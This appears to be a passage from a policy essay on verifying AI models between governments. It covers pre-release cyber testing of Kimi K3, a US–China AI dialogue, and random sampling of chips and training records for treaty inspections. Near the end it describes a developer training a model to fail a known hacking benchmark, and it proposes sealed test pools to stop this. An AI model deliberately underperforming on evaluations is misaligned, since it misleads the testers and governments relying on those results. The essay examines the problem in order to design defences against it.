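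UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were available. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The two institutes ran only "a selective set" of hacking tests because of "the specifics" of how the model was hosted, and did not elaborate. They may have been unwilling to send private test items to servers they did not control, but limits on speed or access would explain it equally well.

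Because of this selection, the institutes' estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone and was less certain than their estimates for other models. Kimi K3 did not produce the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models produced it on about 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. UK AISI had said it would test the model on the same basis as the others once that happened.

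That autumn there was a similar gap between the announcement of the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the release of its weights, which Moonshot planned for no later than 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it had removed hacking material from the training data, and that this had lowered the model's score on its internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. Nobody had checked those figures independently. A foreign government that wanted to check them before the weights were released would have had to use servers outside its control, but it would have had a good public reason to ask about hacking. A question about hacking water plants would not have stood out among the other test questions.

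Standard test batteries may not satisfy governments for long. In a report on Chinese models, which has a classified annex, staff and members of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour and security could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Testers who look for such differences will need unusual questions, which are the hardest to explain to a host that can read them.

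No government appears to have drawn a test battery at random to hide a tip. The American and British institutes have had little need to, because they can download most of the Chinese models they want to examine. The Chinese government's methods for testing closed American models are not public.

### Washington and Beijing start talking

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other test its AI models. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November. The passages quoted from the two governments' announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also promise a channel for reporting incidents, but do not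 mention testing.

In a November speech in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He hoped to advance the dialogue during a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays an Indian newspaper's account of the speech.

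An exchange of methods would let each side explain how it tests its own companies' models, but it would not give either side access to the other's models. It might also make later tests easier for the host to interpret, because a host that knows the tester's usual battery can spot a departure from it. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents but not to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

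### Sampling chips and training records

Researchers who design verification for future AI agreements have paid more attention to random sampling, though they use it to catch violations rather than to hide tips. Much of their work concerns the specialised chips on which companies train large models. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is working on. The developer would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots on a sample of chips match those records.

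The IAEA's formula for measuring containers gives a rough idea of how many checks inspectors would need. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its operator uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing it need to examine about 300 chips. They could check training records in a similar way, by repeating randomly chosen short stretches of the calculation and comparing the results. If a developer had falsified 100 stretches out of 10,000, inspectors would need to repeat about 295, or 3% of the original work.

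These samples could hide a tip roughly as well as an inspection of a declared chemical plant could. Chips often sit in racks of 72, and a random sample of 300 chips from the data centre would include at least one from any given rack about 19% of the time. If an informer had named a rack and inspectors made sure to include it, its appearance in the sample would be about five times as likely with the tip as without it.

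*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that inspections of AI chips could follow methods that states accepted for nuclear facilities. Its main concern about secrecy is protecting the host, since companies and armies would fear that inspectors might steal their data and software. It recommends developing inspection methods that protect those secrets, and starting with a limited system that governments could expand later.

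One of the paper's example rules would require a developer to stop training a large model once its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark. The treaty would then determine what the testers ask, so a question about hacking would reveal no special suspicion. But a developer that knew the benchmark could train its model to fail it. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing on a large pool of sealed test items and drawing the battery only after the developer had submitted the model. The draw would work like the mailbox system at fuel plants.
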